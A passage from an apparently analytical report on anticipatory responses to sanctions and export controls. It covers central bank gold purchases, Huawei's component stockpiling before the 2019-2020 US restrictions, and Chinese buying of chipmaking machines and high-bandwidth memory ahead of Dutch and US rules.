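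They then tested whether countries under financial sanctions from the United States, the EU, the UK or Japan hold more gold. They used a Tobit model, a regression for outcomes with fixed limits, because gold's share of reserves must be between 0 and 100 per cent. The model controls for the year and factors such as inflation, trade, public debt, domestic gold production and the exchange rate system. In 1,293 annual observations, sanctions were associated with a gold share about 2 percentage points higher. The difference was 4 points when several of the four issuers imposed sanctions together, and 1 point, which was not statistically significant, when only one did. This makes sense because a country facing only US sanctions can switch to euros, as Russia did. Sanctions were also associated with holdings about 130 tonnes larger, but by this measure the difference was greater for sanctions by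 a single issuer.

Sanctions accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in gold shares between countries that the model could explain, or 6 per cent among emerging and developing economies. Domestic gold production accounted for 34 per cent in the full sample.

The case histories are also weaker evidence than they first appear. Arslanalp and colleagues point out that five of the ten largest annual increases in gold's share of reserves came in the year of sanctions or the two years after, but three of those five were in Belarus. One of the three followed trade sanctions by Russia, and Paraguay's increase in 2012 followed measures by South American blocs. Neither Russia nor those blocs issue a major reserve currency, so fear that they would freeze reserves is unlikely to have motivated these two increases.

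This research mostly measures how countries react to sanctions already in force. A country under limited sanctions may well buy gold because it expects a freeze next, but the model does not separate that motive from a response to existing sanctions. McDowell's comparison comes closer to measuring anticipation because it includes countries at higher risk of US sanctions as well as those already under them. Both groups bought more gold per year between 2008 and 2020 than unsanctioned countries did. The number of countries under a US financial sanctions programme rose from four in 2000 to 21 in 2020, giving governments more examples to learn from.

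*Hedging Sanctions Risk* (Ferranti, 2025) finds that between 2016 and 2021, gold's share of reserves rose more in countries that were more likely to face US sanctions. This finding comes closest to showing early preparation, but it is a correlation, and the countries most at risk of US sanctions differ from the rest in other ways. Their gold shares could also have risen more without any purchases if they had started with more gold and its price went up. Ferranti is a senior fellow at a Bitcoin policy group and uses the result to argue that Bitcoin could serve the same purpose. His affiliation is a reason for caution about his conclusions on Bitcoin, rather than about the gold data.

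Weiss reports that the link between sanctions and larger gold holdings, which both Arslanalp and colleagues and McDowell found, probably depends on a few influential observations from a small number of countries. He provides the details only on request, so readers cannot check the claim from his paper. It is still plausible, because Belarus often appears among the largest increases.

### Did gold replace dollars?

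Weiss found that Russia, China and Türkiye bought gold and moved away from the dollar, but few other central banks that bought gold did both. Those three countries accounted for 64 per cent of all central bank gold purchases after 2008. Poland, the fourth-largest buyer, held an average of 38 per cent of its foreign currency in dollars in the five years before it began buying gold, and 41 per cent in 2023. Brazil bought gold in several years and kept its dollar share above 80 per cent.

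Public data leave gaps, because 62 countries held more gold at the end of 2023 than at the end of 2008 and fewer than 30 of them disclose their currencies. Weiss therefore turned to confidential US records of what foreign governments and central banks buy, for the years 2012 to 2023. In simplified form, his model is:

Gold(i,t) = a(i) + d(t) + b × US(i,t) + c × US(i,t) × P(t) + other terms + error

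Gold and US are country i's net purchases of gold and of US assets in year t, in dollars. As in Allen's trade model, a(i) and d(t) account for differences between countries and between years. P equals 1 in 2022 and 2023, after the freeze of Russia's reserves, and 0 before. If central banks sold US assets to buy gold, b would be negative. If the freeze had led them to do this more, c would be negative too.

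Over the whole period, Weiss found no significant relationship between governments' purchases of US assets and their purchases of gold, except in one version of the model, and that result disappeared when Türkiye was excluded. In 2022 and 2023, governments that bought more US assets also tended to buy more gold, and this relationship was significant in every version.

This is good evidence against a general flight from the dollar, but it does not rule out fear of sanctions as a motive for buying gold. A central bank with growing reserves can buy gold as insurance and still add to its dollars. Weiss accepts that, without the freeze, central banks might have bought less gold and more US assets. He also leaves out Russia and China, which is reasonable in a study of how widespread the behaviour is, but they are the two large countries with the clearest motive. Central banks may also buy gold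 without reporting it. Industry estimates of total official purchases after 2021 are more than twice the reported figures.

His data give little sign that the freeze led two of the best-known buyers to buy more gold. India added 119.2 tonnes in 2020 and 2021 but only 49.5 tonnes in 2022 and 2023. Poland added 125.7 tonnes in 2018 and 2019 and 127.8 tonnes in 2022 and 2023.

### How reserves respond to geopolitical shocks

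*Fool's Gold?* (Arvai, Coimbra and Pinchetti, 2026) models how a foreign central bank chooses between bonds and gold. A bond is worth its expected repayment plus the convenience of being easy to sell. If p is the probability of sanctions and k is the share of the bond's value that sanctions would destroy, the expected repayment on each dollar is 1 − p × k. With invented figures of 4 per cent for p and 50 per cent for k, it is 98 cents. Gold avoids the loss but is harder to use. Central banks therefore prefer bonds in quiet times, when p is close to zero, and shift towards gold when p rises in a crisis.

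In this model, a bond issuer gains more from sanctions when its rival holds more of its debt. A rival that sells in advance would therefore lose less and also make sanctions less attractive to the issuer. The model simplifies by treating a freeze as a partial default, although a frozen asset still has a legal owner who may get it back.

Arvai and colleagues tested whether countries hold more gold when geopolitical risk rises, using the reserves of 37 countries from 1985 to 2024. They left out China because of doubts about its data. They measured risk by how often newspapers reported wars, military tension, terrorism and diplomatic conflict involving a country, then followed its reserves for three years after that measure rose by one standard deviation, a typical-sized movement. Gold's share of reserves rose by 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points later in that period, and the quantity of gold rose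 by roughly 0.5 to 1.5 per cent.

The response was stronger among countries that vote with the United States at the UN less often than the median country does. After three years, their gold share had risen by up to 0.8 percentage points more than that of other countries, and their gold holdings by up to 5 per cent more. Fear of losing access to dollars would produce this difference, but a general wish for safety in dangerous times would not obviously do so.

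However, the effects are small, and some of the estimates have wide margins of error. Newspaper reports of war are also an imprecise measure of sanctions risk. A country with a conflict on its border might buy gold because it expects its own currency to collapse, and how it votes at the UN may be correlated with other traits, such as a weaker financial system. The study therefore supports a link between political distance from the United States and gold buying in tense times, but it does not show when countries bought gold relative to a particular threat of sanctions.

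### Price gains, inflation and ordinary diversification

Gold rose from 10 per cent of central bank reserves in January 2019 to over 22 per cent in August 2025, mostly because its price rose rather than because central banks moved out of foreign currencies. If a tenth of a country's reserves are in gold and the price triples, gold's share rises to a quarter without any purchases. In the IMF note *Gold in Central Bank Reserves*, Mak and Vaccaro-Grange (2026) calculate that the value of central banks' gold grew by 268 per cent between 2018 and 2025, while the quantity grew by only about 8.5 per cent. Nearly two-thirds of the gain in value went to central banks that held almost the same quantity of gold throughout.

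Rising gold prices can't explain the purchases themselves. Central banks bought between 270 and 650 tonnes of gold a year from 2011 to 2021, then more than 1,000 tonnes a year from 2022 to 2024. Private Banker International's *Gold overtakes US Treasuries as top global reserve asset* gives 850 tonnes for 2025. Rising prices also don't undermine the estimates of Arvai and colleagues, who adjusted gold shares for price changes and measured quantities.

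Inflation is a better rival explanation for the jump in central banks' gold buying in 2022, when prices were rising quickly in many countries. Türkiye, the largest declared buyer, had very high inflation. But Mak and Vaccaro-Grange find that gold's protection against unexpected inflation weakened considerably after the pandemic, and central banks kept buying at a high rate after inflation had eased. Some reserve managers may still believe gold is a hedge against inflation.

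Central banks cite diversification more than any other reason for holding gold. In a 2026 survey of more than 70 central banks, described in OMFIF's *The golden shift* (2026), 68 per cent gave this reason. Protection against geopolitical risk came second at 51 per cent, up 11 percentage points from 2024. Geopolitical risk is a broader concern than sanctions, though, and in a 2024 survey by the World Gold Council, an industry body, roughly a quarter of central banks gave sanctions or expected changes in the monetary system as an influence. These answers are an imperfect guide, because a central bank that fears US sanctions has reason not to say so, and "diversification" can describe almost any motive.

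The location of the gold may be more revealing, because gold held in New York protects against inflation as well as gold held at home does, but not against a US freeze. Bindseil and colleagues report that the share of surveyed central banks storing gold at home rose from 35 per cent in 2023 to 59 per cent in 2025. But Germany brought 674 tonnes home from New York and Paris by 2017, and the Netherlands moved 122.5 tonnes from New York in 2014, when neither had much reason to fear US sanctions. Storing gold at home is therefore strong evidence of preparation for sanctions only alongside other steps, such as Russia's withdrawal from US institutions and its purchases of yuan.

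There is good evidence that Russia acted in anticipation of sanctions, and reasonable evidence that a small group of countries at odds with the United States did too. For most other buyers, diversification explains the purchases at least as well.

### The cost of moving into gold

A central bank that buys gold to prepare for sanctions risks losing money if the price falls. Gold reached a record of $5,589 an ounce on 28 January 2026 and then fell by about 25 per cent, towards $4,000. Bindseil and colleagues attribute the fall to investors selling gold to raise cash as technology shares dropped, and to expectations that US interest rates would stay high. A central bank that moved $10 billion into gold at the peak would have lost about $2.5 billion, compared with an expected loss of $200 million from keeping bonds, using the invented figures above for the risk of sanctions. A bank that bought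 in February 2022 would have done much better, since gold rose by 180 per cent between then and February 2026.

Large purchases would also push up the price of gold. Bindseil and colleagues consider a case in which countries with net foreign assets replace $1 trillion of them a year with gold. At $4,000 an ounce, a year's world mine production of about 3,500 tonnes is worth only $450 billion. The price would need to reach about $8,460 if all the gold came from mines, or about $5,940 if private owners also sold some of theirs. These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, because they depend on assumptions about mining costs and how readily owners sell. It is more certain that a country buying quickly pays more and may lose heavily when the price falls back, while one buying slowly leaves its foreign assets exposed to sanctions for longer.

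Gold is also less convenient in the emergencies that reserves are meant for. About $134 billion of gold trades in London each day, while daily trading in US Treasury bonds exceeds $1 trillion. Weiss found that countries that sell large amounts of gold tend to have few other reserves left. Türkiye nevertheless sold or lent about 130 tonnes in early 2026, after the Iran war began. It had bought 220 tonnes since 2022.

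## Huawei and the first chip controls, 2018 to 2022

Huawei, China's largest maker of telecoms equipment, is the best-documented case of a company stockpiling chips because it feared US controls. It was already building a stockpile when BIS put it on the Entity List in May 2019, and it bought much more over the following year. The stockpile helped keep its network business going but only delayed the collapse of its phone business. When the United States restricted exports of accelerators in 2022, buyers had almost no notice, and the best-known Chinese owner of accelerators seems to have bought them for reasons other than fear of controls.

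### The ban on ZTE

In March 2017 ZTE, Huawei's smaller Chinese rival, agreed to pay $1.19 billion for illegally shipping equipment to Iran and North Korea and misleading the US authorities. The settlement included a suspended denial order, which would cut ZTE off from American goods and technology if the company broke the terms. BIS activated the order on 15 April 2018 because ZTE had made further false statements, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Secretary Ross Announces Activation of ZTE Denial Order* (2018).

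US companies supplied an estimated 25 to 30 per cent of the components in ZTE's products, including Qualcomm's phone chips, according to a legal note on JD Supra. Losing them brought ZTE to a standstill because it could not sell phones without processors, even if it could get the other parts elsewhere. ZTE had known about the suspended order for more than a year, and few companies receive so specific a threat. Yet it evidently did not hold enough parts to keep going when BIS activated the order.

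President Trump then intervened at the request of China's leader, Xi Jinping. A new settlement in June, described in an order by the Bureau of Industry and Security, required ZTE to pay another $1 billion. The ban ended after about three months, so a three-month stock of parts would have lasted ZTE through it. Other Chinese companies could see that Washington could stop a large manufacturer within weeks, but also that such a ban might be temporary.

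Huawei had good reason to think it might be next after ZTE. In December 2018 Canada arrested its chief financial officer, Meng Wanzhou, at the US government's request. A month later US prosecutors charged the company with fraud and sanctions violations connected with Iran, as Huawei's *2018 Annual Report* discloses. The ZTE case had also centred on dealings with Iran.

### What Huawei bought before its listing

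Accounts differ on when Huawei began to stockpile. The company claimed to have started before the ZTE ban (Fortune, 2019). People familiar with the matter said it had been hoarding components since at least mid-2018, according to another outlet's article that Fortune (2019) carried. Cheng, Li and Liu (2019), in *Huawei stockpiled 12 months of parts ahead of US ban*, reported that Huawei told suppliers around November 2018 that it wanted a year's stock of crucial components. A later report, summarised in Thurrott's *Huawei’s Plan for the U.S. Blacklisting?*, puts the start just after Meng's arrest. These accounts could all describe stages of one programme that grew as the threat became more serious.

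Huawei's accounts support the claim that it was stockpiling in 2018. The table combines figures from Huawei's 2018 and 2019 annual reports. The last row divides the value of its raw materials by the average daily cost of the goods it sold.

| Billion yuan, except last row | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Raw materials at year end | 19.0 | 35.4 | 58.5 |
| Finished goods at year end | 17.0 | 26.3 | 52.2 |
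| All inventories and contract costs at year end | 72.4 | 96.5 | 167.4 |
| Cost of goods sold during the year | 292.6 | 375.6 | 456.6 |
| Raw materials, in days of goods sold | 24 | 34 | 47 |

Huawei's stock of raw materials rose by 87 per cent in 2018, while its cost of goods sold rose by 28 per cent. If both had grown at the same rate as the cost of goods sold, Huawei would have ended the year with about 24 billion yuan of raw materials instead of 35 billion. The extra 11 billion yuan, or about $1.6 billion, is a rough estimate of its early buying up to the end of 2018. The estimate leaves out purchases between January and May 2019 and any parts that suppliers or Huawei's 62 contract manufacturers held for it. It may also include stock for new products, or parts that Huawei bought early to avoid tariffs.

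Estimates of how long the stock would last ranged from three months, among analysts, to the year that Huawei had requested. Notebookcheck, citing a Nikkei report, gave 6 to 12 months for key parts and about three months for others. Huawei's accounts show that it could not have held a year's supply of every part, but it could have held that much of a few essential ones. If those parts made up 5 per cent of costs, a year's supply would have cost about 19 billion yuan, just over half the value of the raw materials Huawei held at the end of 2018. Huawei also had reason to exaggerate its stock, because its customers were buying networks that would need support for years.

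Two other sources are consistent with the suppliers' accounts of this buying, though neither shows how much Huawei bought. The Council on Foreign Relations argued that a large build-up of chips at Huawei would fit China's trade data for late 2018. The brokerage CLSA said that Huawei's purchases had created "fake" demand for components, according to PhoneArena's *Huawei built up a year's worth of chip inventory expecting a ban*. The suppliers' accounts are the best evidence of motive, because they describe what Huawei requested months before the listing.

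Huawei was also looking for new suppliers and designing more of its own chips. Two days after the listing was announced, He Tingbo, president of Huawei's chip unit HiSilicon, said in a public memo that the unit had spent years developing backup chips for such an event. HiSilicon's designs reduced Huawei's need for American chips, but the unit still relied on foreign foundries, above all TSMC, to manufacture them.

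The evidence on borrowing is less clear. Huawei's long-term debt rose by 73 per cent in 2018, and in late December a subsidiary signed a syndicated loan agreement, from which it had drawn 14 billion yuan by the following March. Huawei said that it borrowed in 2018 mainly to invest in research and its brand, and it added business continuity to the list only in the next year's report. It may have borrowed because it feared sanctions, or because it needed cash while its revenue was growing by almost 20 per cent a year.

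### Stocking up between two rules

BIS announced Huawei's addition to the Entity List on 15 May 2019 and published the rule six days later, naming Huawei and 68 affiliates outside the United States (Davis Polk, *U.S. Government Takes Aim at China With Entity List Additions*, 2019). It also issued a 90-day temporary licence (McGrath, *US Grants 90-Day Reprieve for Huawei Suppliers*, 2019). The licence was largely limited to keeping existing networks and phones running, so it did not give Huawei a general opportunity to stockpile.

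The listing still left Huawei ways to buy chips. It covered only exports from the United States and foreign-made goods with enough American content, so US companies could lawfully keep selling Huawei some of the chips they made abroad, and TSMC could keep making HiSilicon's designs. Huawei therefore had a year to prepare for a stricter rule, and some of its purchases after the listing were made early in anticipation of that rule.

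Huawei's inventories rose by 73 per cent in 2019, while revenue rose by 19 per cent. By the same method as for 2018, we estimate that raw materials were about 29 billion yuan (roughly $4 billion) above the level expected from sales, compared with 11 billion a year earlier. More than half of the extra stock therefore arrived in 2019, though some of it came before May. Huawei's debts to suppliers rose by 41 billion yuan, equal to more than half of the increase in inventories, so supplier credit may have financed much of that increase.

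Some reports overstated the stockpile. Thurrott reported that Huawei spent $23.45 billion on it in 2019. At the exchange rate of May 2020, that sum matches the value of Huawei's entire inventory at the end of 2019, which included finished phones and equipment already on its way to customers. Raw materials accounted for only a third of the inventory's increase that year, and finished goods for slightly more. The increase in finished goods is harder to interpret. Huawei might have turned parts into products while it could, built up equipment for new 5G networks, or been left with phones that were hard to sell abroad because new models had lost access to Google's apps.

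Huawei mainly bought parts it could not easily replace. By May 2020 it held one and a half to two years' supply of Intel server processors and Xilinx programmable chips, according to CnTechPost's *Huawei has stockpiled US chips for 2 years' use including Intel CPU* (2020), citing another Nikkei report. Huawei needed these chips for its base stations and cloud business and had no long-term alternative ready. Memory chips were easier to buy from several suppliers, and Huawei stocked them from Kioxia of Japan, Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea, and Micron of the United States.

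Huawei shipped 240 million phones in 2019, the first year of the controls, 17 per cent more than in 2018, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei’s Revenue Hits Record $122 Billion in 2019 Despite U.S. Ban*. The company still estimated that the US measures had cost it $12 billion in revenue (Barrett, 2020, *Huawei blames U.S. ban for $12 billion in lost revenue last year*). The stockpile explains only part of the growth, since many suppliers could still deliver. It also did not help with Google's apps, which depended on a software licence that Huawei could not stockpile.

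### The TSMC cut-off of 2020

On 15 May 2020 BIS closed the largest gap in its controls on Huawei by extending the foreign direct product rule. Foreign foundries now needed a licence to use American equipment to make chips designed by Huawei, which covered HiSilicon's Kirin phone processors and network chips.

The rule's 120-day grace period applied only to chips already in production on 15 May, which could be delivered until mid-September. TSMC said in July that it had taken no new orders from Huawei since the announcement. The number of chips Huawei could receive during the grace period therefore depended on how many it had ordered beforehand.

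Huawei had about three months of public warning before the May 2020 rule, because newspapers had reported since February that US officials were considering such a rule. The Financial Express' *Huawei to stockpile more chips as US tightens technology restrictions* quotes industry analyst Ma Jihua as saying that Huawei could have seen the rule coming and had placed orders just before the deadline. He also expected TSMC to hurry production for a customer it was about to lose. Ma offered this as commentary in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Huawei probably did buy chips early, but neither it nor TSMC disclosed the size of the orders.

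Annual accounts cannot show how large Huawei's stock was in September 2020, because it could have shrunk by December. Huawei's *2020 Annual Report* shows inventories almost unchanged at 167.7 billion yuan. Debts to suppliers fell by 45 per cent, while advance payments to them tripled to 8.8 billion yuan. Huawei may have been buying less by the end of the year, paying sooner to secure deliveries, or both.

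Huawei's accounts show one cost of preparing for a ban. The company wrote down 3.8 billion yuan of inventory in 2019, compared with 5 million the year before, because it might not be able to use some of its materials and half-finished products. By the end of 2020 it had also set aside 15.4 billion yuan for losses on purchase contracts it could not cancel, up from 4.5 billion. A phone maker without processors may never use the screens and cameras it has stocked or ordered, but it still has to pay for them.

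In August 2020 BIS extended the licence requirement to chips that other companies had designed, if the chips were made using American technology. Until then Huawei could have replaced its own processors with standard ones from a supplier such as MediaTek of Taiwan.

### How long the stock lasted

Huawei launched its next flagship phone, the Mate 40, in October 2020 with Kirin processors that TSMC had made before the cut-off. Huawei could supply only a limited number of the phones. The research firm IDC estimated that Huawei shipped over 40 per cent fewer phones in the last quarter of 2020 than a year earlier, and that its shipments for the whole year fell to about 189 million. In November Huawei sold its cheaper brand, Honor, whose phones needed the same scarce chips. Revenue from phones and other consumer products fell by about half in 2021, partly because Huawei had sold Honor.

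Some processors lasted much longer than these figures might suggest. Counterpoint Research, another market research firm, did not put HiSilicon's share of the phone processor market at zero until the third quarter of 2022, two years after the cut-off. Huawei had made the stock last by selling far fewer phones. A hypothetical stock of 60 million processors, for example, would last three months at the 2019 rate of 240 million phones a year, but two years if sales fell to 30 million a year. Reports of "months of cover" usually assume that the buyer will keep using parts at the same rate, which a company running out of an essential part will not do.

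The stockpile helped the network business more, where revenue was steady in 2020 and fell by less than a tenth in 2021. Base stations sell in smaller numbers than phones, so a given stock of chips lasts longer. But some American suppliers had also obtained licences to sell Huawei certain products, and Chinese operators were building 5G networks regardless of Huawei's foreign sales, so it is unclear how much of the business would have survived without the stockpile.

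Huawei meets most of the tests for anticipation. Its inventory grew faster than its sales before the listing, suppliers described its orders as preparation, and it concentrated on parts that were hard to replace. The purchases gave Huawei time, some of which it used to develop the AI chips that it later sold as substitutes for Nvidia's.

### The accelerator letters of 2022

The US government gave much less warning when it began restricting accelerators. On 26 August 2022 it told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence, effective immediately, to export its A100 and forthcoming H100 to China. AMD received a similar instruction covering its MI250. BIS announced the general rule on 7 October, and the restrictions on advanced chips took effect two weeks later.

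The letters came six weeks before the rule, but they restricted the most important products immediately. Nvidia needed a licence to ship an A100 to a Chinese customer from the day it received the letter. Buyers could still look for chips that distributors and server makers already held in China, or for unrestricted accelerators they could get before late October. Nvidia dominated the market, so there were few good alternatives.

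Nvidia seems to have been surprised too. The sales forecast it had issued two days before the letter included about $400 million of potential sales to China that quarter that might now need a licence. If those sales were all A100s, at an assumed $10,000 each, they would have amounted to 40,000 chips. To double a quarter's purchases, Chinese buyers would have needed to guess by early summer that controls were coming and persuade Nvidia to supply another 40,000.

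Some Chinese buyers could have anticipated the 2022 controls, since the US government had been adding Chinese AI companies and supercomputer makers to the Entity List since 2019 and the industry knew what had happened to Huawei. But those earlier measures applied to named organisations, whereas the 2022 controls also covered companies that had never been accused of anything. There is no good evidence of a general rush for accelerators before the August 2022 letters. The larger purchases came afterwards, when buyers knew that the rules could tighten again.

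### High-Flyer's 10,000 chips

The Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, which uses AI to trade, owned a large number of A100s before the controls. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, set up the AI developer DeepSeek in 2023, and DeepSeek's later success made the purchase look like foresight.

High-Flyer began buying graphics processors long before any control on accelerators. Liang said it went from a single processor to 100 in 2015 and 1,000 in 2019, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. The fund's first large computer had 1,100 processors and cost about 200 million yuan. The second, two years later, had about 10,000 A100s and cost 1 billion yuan, according to 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023). Fortune (2025), citing the Financial Times, dates the purchase of thousands of Nvidia chips to 2021. Only four other Chinese companies, all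 large technology companies, had as many at the time.

Liang said he bought the chips to run larger experiments and to find a model that could describe the whole financial market. In a 2023 interview quoted by Fortune (2025), he compared the purchases to buying a piano, which people do because they can afford one and have someone eager to play it. A business partner recalled not taking Liang seriously when he talked about a 10,000-chip cluster at their first meeting.

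Liang gave these interviews after the controls had begun, and a Chinese founder might prefer not to say that he had bought American chips to get ahead of a ban. The evidence still favours his account. The purchase fits an existing pattern, since High-Flyer had increased its computing power roughly tenfold between 2015 and 2019 and did so again with the second computer. It also came at least eight months before the letters to Nvidia and AMD, when there was no known threat of a general ban on A100s. High-Flyer also put the chips to use, whereas a company preparing for a shortage might have kept some in reserve. Fear of future controls may have contributed to the decision, but nothing on record shows that High-Flyer would have bought fewer chips without it.

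Although the chips had been bought for other reasons, they let DeepSeek start with computing power that a new Chinese company could no longer lawfully buy from Nvidia. It was still not enough to compete with OpenAI and Meta, according to UTS's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI*, and DeepSeek had to find more efficient ways to train its models. In 2024 Liang said that money had never been the company's problem and that the obstacle was the export controls on advanced chips.

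## Early buying of machines, memory and Nvidia chips, October 2022 to April 2025

After October 2022, Chinese companies could guess fairly well what Washington would restrict next. The first rules covered the fastest accelerators and the most advanced American chipmaking machines, but left out high-bandwidth memory, much foreign machinery and accelerators just below the performance limits. Chinese companies then bought large amounts of all three. The evidence of early buying is strongest for memory, where one estimate puts purchases in the last month before the restrictions at about a year's supply. It is weaker for machines, because suppliers were also filling a backlog of old orders. Orders for Nvidia's H20 chip were enormous, but Nvidia delivered less than half before the US government stopped sales.

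### Chipmaking machines before the Dutch rule

Chinese chip factories depend on American toolmakers, Japanese ones such as Tokyo Electron, and above all ASML of the Netherlands. ASML makes lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon wafers with light. It could not sell China its most advanced type, so Chinese buyers wanted the older deep ultraviolet machines. DIGITIMES (2023) reported that a Dutch licence requirement for the better of these machines applied from 1 September 2023, but the requirement took full effect only on 1 January 2024.

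China's imports of chipmaking machines fell in the first seven months of 2023, then surged as the Dutch deadline approached. Mobile World Live's *China chipmaking equipment imports soar* (2024) puts imports for January to July at $21.6 billion in 2022 and $18 billion in 2023, a fall of 17 per cent. Imports for the whole of 2023 rose by 14 per cent to almost $40 billion, according to the Taipei Times (2024), still below the $41 billion that Quartz (2024) gives for 2021. Subtracting the January to July figures from the annual totals leaves about $13.5 billion for the last five months of 2022 and $22 billion for the same months of 2023, a rise of more than 60 per cent. Part of this rise was a recovery, because the US rule of October 2022 had probably depressed imports late that year. The calculation assumes that Mobile World Live and the Taipei Times use the same customs categories.

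Imports rose more steeply in the narrower category of equipment for making integrated circuits. Hsiao's *China imports over 400 lithography machines from the Netherlands* puts them at $27.4 billion in 2023, up 46 per cent. From September, each month's imports were about double those of a year earlier. Asia Business Daily's *Preparing for Western Sanctions... China Imports Record-High Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment in June-July* reports a record $5 billion for June and July 2023. That figure probably also comes from a narrower category, since $5 billion would be ordinary for two months in the broader one.

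In December 2023, the last month before the rule took full effect, China imported $1.1 billion of lithography machines from the Netherlands. This was almost 1,000 per cent more than a year earlier, a percentage that is so large mainly because the earlier figure was so small. At an assumed $50 million per machine, imports rose from two machines to 22. That is still a lot for one month, and the timing is consistent with buying ahead of the deadline.

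ASML's accounts show the same rise. The figures below give China's share of ASML's machine sales and come from DIGITIMES and Wccftech's *ASML, AMAT Among Firms That Sold Record $26 Billion Chip Equipment* (2024).

| Period | China's share, % |
|---|---:|
| 2022, full year | 14 |
| January to March 2023 | 8 |
| April to June 2023 | 24 |
| July to September 2023 | 46 |
| October to December 2023 | 39 |
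| January to March 2024 | 49 |
| April to June 2024 | 49 |

China's share of ASML's machine sales can rise because other customers buy less. ASML's total sales fell by 27 per cent, from €7.24 billion in the last quarter of 2023 to €5.29 billion in the first quarter of 2024, according to RTÉ (2024). If machine sales fell at the same rate, the value of sales to China fell by about 8 per cent even as China's share reached a record.

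### ASML's unfilled orders

ASML had a different explanation for the rise. On a mid-2023 investor call transcribed by AlphaStreet, the company said it had met well under half of its Chinese customers' demand over the previous two years. Customers elsewhere were now postponing deliveries, partly because their factories weren't ready, and Chinese customers took the machines instead. A company that ordered ten machines in 2021 and received four would show a jump in purchases when the other six arrived in 2023, even if the Dutch rule had no effect on its orders.

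ASML had a reason to give this explanation, since governments might have objected if it had said it was helping customers beat a deadline. But it had described the shortage consistently since before the surge. Demand for deep ultraviolet machines exceeded the company's capacity by 50 per cent in 2022 and by 20 per cent in early 2023, according to ASML (2023). Shen Bo, the head of its China business, told reporters later in 2023 that clients wanted their orders as soon as possible and that ASML was making up for the "debts" of the previous two years, the South China Morning Post reported. Customers who had waited two years would have wanted fast delivery even without a deadline.

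ASML's own forecast helps to separate the two explanations. In April 2023 the company said that Chinese customers made up just over 20 per cent of its backlog and that it expected them to account for a similar share of machine sales that year. The actual share was 29 per cent. The difference of up to 9 percentage points was worth at most about €2.5 billion, based on total sales of €27.6 billion, which include services. Further postponements by other customers explain some of the difference, and the forecast may already have included some early buying, because the Dutch government had made its plans public by then. The estimate is therefore only a rough guide, but it suggests that most of ASML's Chinese sales in 2023 came from orders it had already expected to fill.

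Outside observers gave early buying more weight. In *China's soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit*, Sander Tordoir, an economist at the Centre for European Reform, attributed the surge to a buying spree "before the drawbridge gets pulled up". *ASML Q1 bookings miss forecast but China sales hold up* (2024) says that customers bought mid-range machines "in part" to get ahead of the restrictions. This partial explanation fits the evidence better, because the backlog explains why Chinese companies had so many machines on order, and the deadline gave them a reason to insist on delivery in 2023.

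Some buyers planned for the published deadline but still missed out. Weeks before the rule took full effect, ASML cancelled shipments of some of the best machines it was still allowed to ship, after a request from the US government. According to TrendForce, ASML reported in January 2024 that the Dutch government had partly revoked its licence to ship two models, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i.

### Why the buying continued in 2024

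Chinese companies kept buying heavily after the Dutch deadline, which suggests they had not only been hurrying to beat it. They imported $25.9 billion of machines in the first seven months of 2024, up 44 per cent on a year earlier. The monthly average of $3.7 billion was below the $4.4 billion of late 2023 but well above the $2.6 billion of early 2023. Bloomberg's *Chinese imports of chip gear hit record $26 billion this year* (2024) attributed the record to companies buying in case the United States and its allies tightened the rules again. Much of it was less advanced equipment that the allies had not yet restricted.

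A worldwide boom is an unlikely explanation, because the chip industry's capital spending, which covers buildings as well as machines, fell by 9.8 per cent in the first half of 2024, according to Mobile World Live. The Chinese government's drive to make more chips at home is a better explanation. China's chip imports fell by 15.4 per cent in 2023 while its machine imports rose, as one would expect of a country building factories to replace foreign supply. Earlier controls had strengthened that drive, but a company that builds a factory because foreign chips are hard to get is not buying machines early, since it would want them even if it were certain that no government would restrict them.

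Gaps between countries' export controls gave buyers another reason to hurry. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis, explains that the United States usually exempts Japanese and Dutch companies from its equipment rules because their governments have controls of their own. Those governments often match new US rules six months later, or never. In the meantime, Chinese factories can order years' worth of Japanese equipment, and the suppliers charge extra for quick delivery.

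Sales figures only partly support this account. China provided 49.9 per cent of Tokyo Electron's revenue in the quarter to June 2024, according to Wccftech's *China gargantuan $25 billion splurge on chipmaking tools in H1 2024* (2024), which cites Nikkei. But it also provided 44 per cent of revenue at KLA, 39 per cent at Lam Research and 32 per cent at Applied Materials, all American companies that the US rules supposedly shut out. The gap between US and allied rules may have mattered for particular machines, but the American companies could evidently still sell China a lot of other equipment.

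Patel and colleagues report that CXMT, China's leading maker of memory chips, expected BIS to put it on the Entity List and stockpiled years' worth of machines in 2024. BIS left it off the list that December, which makes CXMT a clearer case of early buying. *High-Bandwidth Memory* (Grunewald and Akula, 2026) cites an analysis that CXMT probably has enough equipment to produce HBM through 2026 or 2027.

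Stockpiled lithography machines are less secure than stockpiled chips because the machines need parts and maintenance from their manufacturer. In February 2026, Grunewald and Akula urged the US government to press the Netherlands to stop ASML from servicing its machines in China, and possibly to end sales of the remaining deep ultraviolet models. Unlike a sales ban, a servicing ban would gradually reduce the value of machines already bought.

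### Memory before December 2024

The 2022 and 2023 rules restricted AI processors but left China largely free to buy the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) used with them, as CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* explains. Huawei needed HBM for its Ascend accelerators and bought most of it from Samsung. Of the other two makers, Micron had stopped selling HBM to China in 2023, and SK Hynix had already sold nearly all its output through 2025 to other customers. Samsung had more to spare because it had struggled to win orders from Western accelerator makers.

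By August 2024, Chinese companies were stockpiling Samsung's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) chips because they expected new US restrictions. Yang, Potkin and Freifeld (2024) reported in *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs* that Huawei, Baidu and several start-ups had been buying more since early that year. One of their three anonymous sources said China accounted for about 30 per cent of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of 2024. The sources said the size of the stockpile was hard to estimate.

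Buyers did not know where the US government would set the limit. Most of their demand was for HBM2E, two generations behind the best memory, which turned out to be just above the limit. The rule measures memory by bandwidth per square millimetre. CSIS cites an analysis by Timothy Prickett Morgan, co-editor of the technology site The Next Platform, that places HBM2E and everything newer above the limit. Exporting such memory requires a licence that BIS presumes it will refuse, while exports of the older HBM2 can continue under strict conditions.

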